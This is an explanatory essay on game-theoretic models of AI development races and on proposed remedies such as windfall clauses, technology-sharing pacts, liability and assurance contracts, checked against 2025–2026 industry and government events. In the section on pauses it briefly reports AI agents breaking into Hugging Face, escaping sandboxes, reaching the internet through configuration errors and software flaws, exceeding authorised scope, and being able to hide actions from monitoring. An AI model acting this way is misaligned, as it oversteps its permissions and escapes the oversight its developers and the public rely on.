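Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give a large share of any extreme future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d be how bad a company considers it for the prize to go to these causes, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

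winner: 1 − td

loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d),

where e is enmity. The difference between them shrinks from e to e(1 − t). Companies therefore choose their safety levels as if enmity were only

e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

The table shows the effect for two companies with e = 0.5, μ = 2 and d = 0.3, if they sign before learning how capable each of them is.

| Share given away | Enmity that guides safety | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each |
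|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

The companies gain from giving everything away because they no longer have a reason to cut safety. A full pledge is worth signing here if d is below about 0.42. Companies that dislike how the money would be spent will therefore not sign, so the choice of causes matters.

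Companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, a full pledge is worth signing if d is no higher than about 0.67. This limit is above their enmity of 0.5, so companies may agree to give the prize away even if they would rather see a rival keep it.

The main difficulty is making the winner pay, since it might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. The report claims that companies would rarely want to leave the clause after learning one another's capabilities, but it bases this mainly on averages. In the example, the leader gets 0.7 under a full pledge. Without the clause, it would get more than that whenever its lead was above 0.35, which happens in 68 percent of races. So in most races, the company most likely to owe the money would prefer to cancel the agreement.

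A smaller pledge, agreed after capabilities become public, can avoid this problem in close races. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6, pledging to give away 49 percent of the prize is enough to make it fully safe, and raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.85. A leader that would be fully safe without a pledge gains nothing from making one.

### Pledges that wait for other pledges

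No company wants to be the only one that gives its profits away. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* therefore proposes an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. Signing is safe because a company that signs alone owes nothing. Developers could use the same kind of contract to limit the speed of AI development or pause it.

The contract solves the problem of going first, but it doesn't ensure that signatories keep their promise later. As with any joint pause, they would also need penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a trust game they would mainly need a way to check on one another.

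If a contract needs every developer's signature, any one of them can block it. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, all five sign only 59 percent of the time. If four signatures were enough, the contract would take effect 92 percent of the time. But the fifth developer could then race against four restrained rivals, so each of the five would have a reason to be the one that stayed out.

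### Technology in exchange for restraint

A laggard that agrees to stop gives up more than a leader does, because it accepts that it will never catch up. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, examines whether the leader could compensate the laggard with technology. In its model, two states collect AI discoveries, any of which might turn out to be the transformative one that ends the race. Their research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both.

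Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between the states stays the same. The laggard receives tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts doing research, the two go back to competing.

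If ordinary AI discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a pact. If the benefits are larger, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, and the pact may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In an example from *The IAEA Solution*, both states keep the pact if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake the leader. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it is very likely to win anyway.

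Higher stakes can help rivals hold back. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, no gap would lead the rivals to hold back, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race.

Paying the laggard cash to stop racing, instead of sharing technology with it, can fail because the gap between them then grows. The leader will eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing while it still has a chance, and the leader, expecting that, may never offer the money. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that it can still threaten to resume racing.

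The pact can survive some secrecy. For some values in the model, the laggard gains nothing from secret research even if the leader can never carry out inspections, because research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share a discovery at fixed intervals. This version may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that makes no new discoveries may run out of technology to share and appear to be cheating.

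The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted only to ban the spread of weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built their own within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The final text of 1968 promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. That help may have partly undermined the treaty's aim. Some studies have found that countries that receive it are more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. This risk seems greater for AI, because knowledge of ordinary AI is harder to separate from knowledge of dangerous AI.

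### Making developers pay for harm

Liability would weaken the cancellation effect in Tan's model by making a disaster cost more to the developer that caused it. In the earlier example, each developer preferred by 75 to deploy first, with a 15 percent chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 1,000. Suppose that a developer that caused a disaster also had to pay its rival an amount F. Deploying first would then be better by only

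75 − 0.3F,

because the payment adds 0.15F to one developer's expected loss and takes the same amount off the other's. Once F passes 250, each would rather let the other go first.

But a developer can pay only what it has. If it had 100 left after the disaster, deploying first would still be better by 45. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. For liability to work, courts would also have to be functioning after the disaster and have kept up with the technology.

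Liability works better for ordinary accidents, where the victims can identify the company and the company can afford to pay. Askell and colleagues think that liability, regulation and customer pressure explain why drug companies do not race to cut safety as AI developers might. But it can be hard to hold any one company responsible even for smaller harms if they are spread widely, as with a general loss of trust in online information.

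### A fund that the racers pay for

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, from June 2026, proposes a regulator that no government would have to impose. The regulator would arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data and designs, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Labs would take part if the fee was lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves.

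The deals would also speed up AI, so the fee has to cover the extra expected damage. Setting it correctly requires estimates of how much each deal shortens the time to deployment, how quickly safety improves and how bad a disaster would be. There is no agreed way to measure these.

Labs that have met through the regulator could avoid the fee by making their next deal privately. The regulator responds by excluding them from later deals. Suppose each deal is worth 10 to a lab and its share of the fee is 2. Cheating saves the lab 2, but it loses all later deals, each worth 8 after the fee. If the lab values each deal at 90 percent of the one before, those later deals are worth 72 in total, and it stays honest. Near the end of the race, the lab may expect few further deals. If it then values each deal at only 10 percent of the one before, the later deals are worth about 0.9 in total, and it does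 better by cheating.

The proposal fails if more than a certain share of the safety research also makes AI more capable. Beyond that point, even a larger fund cannot bring safety to the required level before the leading lab deploys. In the paper's stricter version, a large enough fund fails even if only a small part of its work makes AI more capable. Doubling the number of deals cuts the time safety research needs by about 30 percent, but at a large scale it halves the time until deployment.

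### Who has to check, enforce and take part

| Device | What others must verify | Outside enforcement | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Progress, including hidden progress unless the danger is high | None | Everyone who could reach the frontier |
| Windfall clause | The winner's profits | Needed against a powerful winner | Every competitor |
| Conditional pledge | That signatories keep their promises | Needed if cheating pays | Every developer the contract names |
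| Technology pact | Sharing and restraint, though not always both | None | The leader and any laggard able to race |
| Liability | Who caused the harm | Courts | Any developer within the courts' reach |
| Matchmaker fund | Private deals and the effects of funded research | None, but the regulator must exclude cheats | At least two labs |

A windfall clause has the unusual advantage that nobody has to verify how careful a company is, because sharing the prize gives the company its own reason to take care. Pacing and technology pacts are better suited to rival states because they need no court to enforce them, but the participants must believe that a breach would restart the race.

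Liability and the matchmaker fund can start with only some developers, but the others then keep racing. The benefit may be small. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab in three reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. A court can make a domestic company pay for the danger it creates, but the company may then lose the race to a foreign rival that the court cannot reach.

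## Do developers and states behave as the models predict?

In the laboratory races, researchers set the payoffs and the winner's prize was worth £2. AI companies and governments have far more at stake, but outsiders see only part of what they do and often have to rely on the companies' own explanations. Even so, events up to November 2026 bear on four predictions that recur in the race models:

- Close rivals reduce safety. Developers that adopted costlier precautions as their rivals caught up, although no law or customer required it, would count against this.
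- Few developers slow down alone. A leading developer that stopped for long enough to lose ground while its rivals carried on would count against this.
- Restraint depends on matching. A developer that kept a costly promise after its rivals had refused to make the same one would count against this.
- States resist limits that favour a rival. A government that gave up part of its lead and got nothing in return would count against this.

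The first prediction does not hold in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can be safer than one in which a desperate developer lags behind.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models and guarding against severe harm. In April 2025 the company added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at once.

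Whether such a clause makes AI more dangerous depends on how a disaster would happen. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing one. If the danger is that criminals will misuse whichever system has the weakest safeguards, a second system with slightly better safeguards adds almost nothing to the risk. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the second one raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would allow weaker safeguards in the first case but not in the second. Polborn's model describes the first case, in which the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for everyone.

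The clause permits weaker safeguards but doesn't require them. If OpenAI used it, that would be evidence that rivalry reduces safety, and outsiders should be able to tell because the company promised to announce any adjustment. The updated framework also relied more on automated tests, which help OpenAI release products faster. Pressure from close rivals could explain that change, but automation can also shorten testing without making it less thorough.

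Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had previously committed the company to pause training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls, and the new version dropped that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

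Anthropic now presents some expensive measures, including the demanding security standard RAND Security Level 4, as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. This reasoning follows the models closely. In the earlier example of an optimist and a pessimist, a pessimist that commits to a pause before its rival has chosen only makes it safe for the optimist to race.

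But GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. It promised less for the future, whereas the models are about the care a developer actually takes. The new policy also commits Anthropic to match a competitor's safety measure if that measure is more effective and Anthropic can adopt it at similar cost. This is the reverse of OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards when a rival is careless. But Anthropic's promise may not cover the expensive precautions that create the dilemma in the models, because it applies only when the cost is similar.

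Anthropic's explanation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons might blame its competitors too. Suppose a company that really was responding to competition would say so nine times in ten, and a company with other reasons would give the same excuse six times in ten. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability that competition was the cause only from 50 to 60 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the pledge was ever firm. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agrees with another writer that the company "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause alone. If that is right, competition may have changed Anthropic's public statements more than its willingness to pause alone.

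### Pauses after security failures

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI did pause training. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI put the pause at two weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another of its models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

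Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that developers sometimes slow down alone, but the models allow for this when a pause reduces the developer's payoff only slightly. In Gan's model of three equal labs, a lab that delays alone by a month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. At that rate, an 11-day delay reduces the payoff by about 1 percent. Even a lab that cared only about its own payoff would accept this loss if the pause raised its chance of avoiding a catastrophe by one part in a hundred, and a lab whose model has just escaped could easily believe that it would. A six-month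 pause would reduce the payoff by about 15 percent, so a pause of that length without any rival joining in would be much stronger evidence against the models' prediction.

The timing of OpenAI's pauses fits a security explanation better than a strategic one. The September pause began when containment failed. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting mistakes in the company's set-up and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including the widely used data-compression tool Brotli. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reasons it gave for stopping and restarting concerned its own systems, not its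 rivals' actions.

The pauses support the LessWrong commenter's objection to the founding model, that real laboratories would take more care once they saw signs of danger. They also bear on Tan's claim that a lesser disaster would not slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. OpenAI stopped training after its incidents without waiting for government action, but only for days or weeks, and Tan could reply that the race then went on as before.

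Fear of liability is another possible motive. In November, California sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state also alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, although the company may have expected one. Liability explains the August pause better than the September one, because the July breach had an obvious victim, whereas OpenAI said it had contained the September escape. The alleged culture would support the prediction about close rivals only if rivalry had caused it, since a company without competitors can also put growth first.

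Commercial motives could explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers do not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI may still have lost sales to its rivals by doing so, but a company with no interest in preventing a catastrophe might have made the same decision.

The two companies paused close together, more likely because of a shared cause than because one was matching the other. The Hugging Face breach set off what ITPro calls a wave of admissions about similar failures, so each company had reason to check its own systems whatever the other did.

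Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the pauses improved safety. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

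### A promise that a rival matched in part

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This is a rare chance to compare two rivals' promises with what they did.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but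 cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment requires. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that it expected to deepen the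 arrangements, and that the industry had no standards for such work yet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met that weaker commitment.

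Altman's pledge followed Amodei's within a day, which supports the idea that rivals match one another's promises. The events give less support to the idea that restraint depends on matching, because Anthropic carried out its pledge a month before OpenAI published its terms and did not make METR's access conditional on what OpenAI offered. Public alarm after the Hugging Face breach could also have led both companies to make the same promise independently.

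Giving outsiders access is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down. According to CNA, companies present evaluators as a safeguard that lets them keep developing at full speed. The two labs resisted most over publication, where both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The models suggest this would happen, since close rivals gain from learning about a competitor's progress and methods.

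Evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier by reporting hidden progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. METR's November study of Anthropic's internal data showed that outsiders can measure how fast a laboratory is improving. OpenAI's assessors instead examine how its models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. Their reports could convince the public that OpenAI is careful but leave Anthropic unsure how fast OpenAI is improving.

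Some important developers do not want a joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. If Meta can reach the frontier, it could undo a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. Meta did sign the Accord, but the Accord sets no limit on the speed of development.

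A real test of the prediction would be a promise that required a sacrifice, such as an agreement among developers to delay their next large training runs by three months. If one developer broke the agreement, the others' response would show how much their restraint depended on everyone else's, and would help show whether they were playing a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma.

### What governments refused and what they agreed

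President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

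The models predict that states will resist limits that favour a rival. Trump's refusal goes further, because a global rule could bind China as well, and in both a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma each side prefers a limit on everyone to a race. Distrust of enforcement or a low estimate of the danger could explain his refusal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, even a state with a 90 percent chance of winning prefers to race when it considers a disaster less bad than a safe victory is good. A president who sees AI as almost completely good may think the risk is well below the 15 percent that the model assumes, which would give him even less reason to stop.

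Trump might also oppose regulation if China had no AI industry, because he expects the technology to bring prosperity and growth. Separating this motive from rivalry would require knowing whether he would accept a rule that slowed China more than the United States. His government's export controls suggest that he would, at least when the rule applies only to China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

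China's position also suits its own interests. In July, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Openly shared technology helps a follower more than a leader, so a follower in a race model would favour it too. But Xi also offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and he may want influence there as much as he wants to catch up with the United States.

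The US and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

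Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November amid new friction over chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

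Neither the warning channel nor the military agreement limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. States can therefore cooperate on AI where doing so barely weakens their relative position. Such agreements might build the trust that a joint slowdown would need, but the chip restrictions of the same week show that the United States was still trying to widen its lead.

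Bessent's remarks also illustrate how hard it is to measure one country's response to another. He said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. That effort could be a reaction to American controls, as in Richardson's equations, or it could equally be an industrial policy that China would have pursued anyway.

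### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave competitive dynamics a severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they saw a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

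If developers and governments made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, the experts put the chance at 7 percent, less than half their estimate without such efforts. Their estimates fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The larger proportional drop for competition suggests that experts consider it more manageable than these other risks. However, the study did not specify the efforts, so some experts may have imagined a binding limit on speed and others only better testing.

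The survey shows what experts fear but does not test whether competition makes developers careless. Its definition of competitive dynamics already included rapid development that raises the risk of unsafe releases. The models may also have influenced the panel's opinions. The Anh Han, who helped develop the evolutionary race model, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric, both co-wrote the paper, and many of its co-authors took part as experts.

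### What a statistical test would require

Comparing many releases would give better evidence. A researcher could record how long developers spend on safety tests and check whether they spend less time when a rival has just launched a strong model. Suppose testing times have a standard deviation of about ten days, and competitive pressure shortens them by five days. The researcher would need about 63 releases under pressure and 63 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance level. If five developers each released six major models a year, this would take more than four years, and the race could change a great deal in that time.

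The researcher would also have to separate the effects of competitive pressure from other causes. New chips or training methods reach several developers at about the same time, so their releases may bunch together even if they ignore one another. Testing times may also fall because automated tests improve. Studying a sudden setback at one company helps rule out shared technology as the cause, because the setback changes the pressure on its rivals without giving them new chips or methods.

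OpenAI's September pause was a setback of this kind. If competition was reducing safety, OpenAI's closest rivals should have used the time to test more. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and rivals could not have been sure how long it would last, so even a real effect might be too small to see. Evaluators working inside several companies could record testing times consistently, which would make longer interruptions in future more informative.

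The table sets the main observations beside explanations that do not depend on a race model.

| Prediction | What happened by November 2026 | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close rivals reduce safety | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's release. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but kept its existing protections. | Anthropic's pledge may never have been firm, and blaming competitors is convenient. |
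| Few developers slow down alone | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for days or weeks, and OpenAI shelved a model. | Security failures, fear of lawsuits and an unreliable product. |
| Restraint depends on matching | OpenAI promised the same outside access as Anthropic but gave less. Anthropic went ahead first. | Public alarm after the Hugging Face breach, and the low cost of outside access compared with slowing down. |
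| States resist limits that favour a rival | The United States rejected global regulation and tightened chip controls, but agreed with China on a warning channel and human involvement in military decisions. | Hopes for economic growth and a low estimate of the danger. |

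## How much can these models tell us?

Competition is only one possible explanation for what developers and governments did up to late 2026. The models cannot show which explanation is right, partly because they contradict one another. For example, an extra competitor makes AI more dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but safer in Polborn's. Most of these contradictions come from differences in a few assumptions about how a race ends, who takes part and where the danger comes from.

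### The finish line and the prize

In the founding model by Armstrong and colleagues, and in many later ones, the race ends when someone builds the first powerful AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that competition over AI has no such endpoint. They say knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress can help its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but rivals could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy.

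Whether a lead is worth a risk can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose a lead is worth 10 a month to a developer, and cutting safety to gain it adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which the developer would lose 10,000. The added expected loss is 100. If rivals catch up after four months, the lead is worth only 40, so the developer keeps its precautions. If the lead lasts five years, it is worth 600, so the developer cuts them.

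Firms may race even without a final prize to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, they earn a continuing stream of profit and still race if the danger is low enough.

The size of the prize also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, one lab wins a prize, but every lab keeps its own business if there is no catastrophe. When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two become more likely to win. Getting further ahead would then improve their odds by more than before, but they would also have more to lose in a catastrophe. They slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example sets the prize at exactly three times, so a small change in that assumption would make rivals either slow down or speed up.

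### Who is racing

Tan calls a symmetric two-player race standard in this kind of economics, but acknowledges that more companies and states may take part. Extra players can make restraint much harder. In the simplest trust game, a developer should hold back if its one rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could make its restraint useless by racing, each must be at least 84 percent likely to hold back.

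Many models also treat a country as one rational decision-maker. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party has elections to win, which may lead it to act against the country's long-term interests. In the simple pause game with a 15 percent risk and maximal enmity, a joint pause is stable if a disaster is at least 2.33 times as bad as victory is good. A country that puts this ratio at 4 would keep to the pause, but a leader who counted only half of the loss, because the rest would come after the next election, would put it at 2 and break the pause.

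### One number for risk and one for safety

In that game, a player who is certain that racing carries a 15 percent risk makes the same choice as one who thinks 5 and 25 percent are equally likely, because only the average risk affects the expected payoff. If players could wait and learn more, the second player would have a reason to delay that the first lacks. A model with a single decision leaves out this benefit of learning more.

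Describing safety with one number can also hide the choice to make the risk and the performance gain equal. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85, which creates a 15 percent risk of disaster and adds 0.15 to the state's performance. The table shows the results for two equal states if the two effects differ, with the largest winner's advantage and uncertainty at 0.1.

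| Risk from racing | Gain in performance | Cost of disaster at which a joint pause is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 6.8 |

In the last row, a state gains a lot of speed by dropping precautions that prevent few disasters. A joint pause then requires a disaster to be more than twice as bad as in the first row, although the risk is the same.

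### When the loser can cause a disaster too

In the simple pause game, if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, then when one player races, the other always does better by racing too. If instead each racing developer's AI has its own 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, even if it comes second, joining a rival in the race raises the total risk from 15 to 28 percent. In that case, with maximal enmity, once a disaster is more than 2.83 times as bad as victory is good, each player does better to pause whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. In a comment below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the post's author notes that this assumption would change the post's result in this way.

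In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, racers are less careful when the loser is also dangerous. The model treats the loser's danger as replacing part of the winner's instead of adding to it.

### Luck, second thoughts and private losses

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the founding model and find that public knowledge of capabilities can become safer than private knowledge, even at high enmity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can adjust their speed at any moment, so two firms that would both race in a one-time prisoner's dilemma can keep to a slower pace.

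Who suffers from a disaster also matters. In Tan's example, deploying first is worth 75 more than following, because both developers would suffer equally if the AI went wrong. If only the developer responsible suffered, as in the evolutionary model by Han and colleagues, deploying first would be worth 75 less than following.

### Quantities that nobody can measure

Enmity, decisiveness and the probability of disaster have no agreed measures, so modellers either assume values for them or choose values that reproduce a result they have already assumed.

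Gan sets the contest's parameters to match an assumed racing speed. That speed determines only the product of the prize's share of the industry's final value and the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, so a contest with a large prize share and low sensitivity can fit as well as one with a small share and high sensitivity.

| Prize's share of industry value | Sensitivity per month | Effect of a one-year head start on a lab's odds against a rival |
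|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.150 | Multiplies them by 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.075 | Multiplies them by 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.050 | Multiplies them by 1.8 |

Labs race at the same speed in all three cases, so a researcher could not tell from their speed which case is correct. The researcher would need separate evidence, such as how many customers switch when a rival releases a better model.

If the prize's share falls to 25 percent but the sensitivity stays at 0.075, labs spend only 8 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

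Published probabilities of disaster are also hard to compare. Gan's 75 percent applies to a takeoff at full speed, while the lower case of 25 percent comes from a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by 2100, which did not assume such a takeoff. Averaging the two figures would not produce a better estimate because they measure different things.

### Proofs and simulated numbers

Some results do not require measurements. Gan proves that a racing lab needs a larger reduction in danger to accept another month of delay than labs under a common rule do. This holds for any positive discount rate, any prize and two or more labs. The 69-month takeoff under a common rule, however, comes from a simulation and depends on the values Gan chose.

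A proof depends on the model's assumptions. Gan proves that racing labs go faster only if slowing down removes more danger at high speed than at low speed. Gan also proves that extra labs increase the pressure to race if all the labs share a fixed total of danger. The finding that total risk rises when each lab adds its own danger comes only from calculations, not a proof.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms race when the danger is low and do not race forever when it is high. The result holds for a whole family of hazard curves, so it does not depend on one convenient formula. But the proof cannot show whether the danger from real AI is low or high in this sense.

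A result is more convincing when several different models produce it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, most factors can raise or lower the risk depending on the others, but greater enmity never lowers it. The same is true in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. *The IAEA Solution* is a possible exception, because in its model a larger loss from defeat can help two states keep the technology pact.

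### What critics and modellers say

Some critics argue that people mistake the fact that developers are racing for proof that racing is in the developers' interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't show that they will win anything by playing chess. Similarly, several cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace worries that people use the supposed race to justify endangering others and to dismiss attempts at coordination.

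*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes the related point that the United States could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if it had never started the race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate their own side's benefits and neglect the alternatives.

These criticisms apply more to political arguments than to formal models, in which modellers have to specify what each side gains and loses. But modellers can build in a conclusion through the choices they allow each side. Abraham and colleagues call their RAND model "mathematically neutral", yet they assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. Countries in the model can choose a slower race but not a lasting ban, so it cannot show whether a ban would be better.

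Modellers give several reasons for keeping their models simple. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was not yet enough data on AI races, and that models could show which outcomes were possible under given conditions. Roussel and colleagues list many features they left out, including a loser that keeps developing its own AI, but warn that adding them could make the model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Abraham and colleagues say that a simple model helps separate the dangers of the technology itself from those that cooperation could remove.

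These are good reasons to use a model to check an argument, but not to treat its output as a forecast. Checking the claim that racing is always the better choice, for example, shows that it holds only if a disaster is not much worse than defeat.

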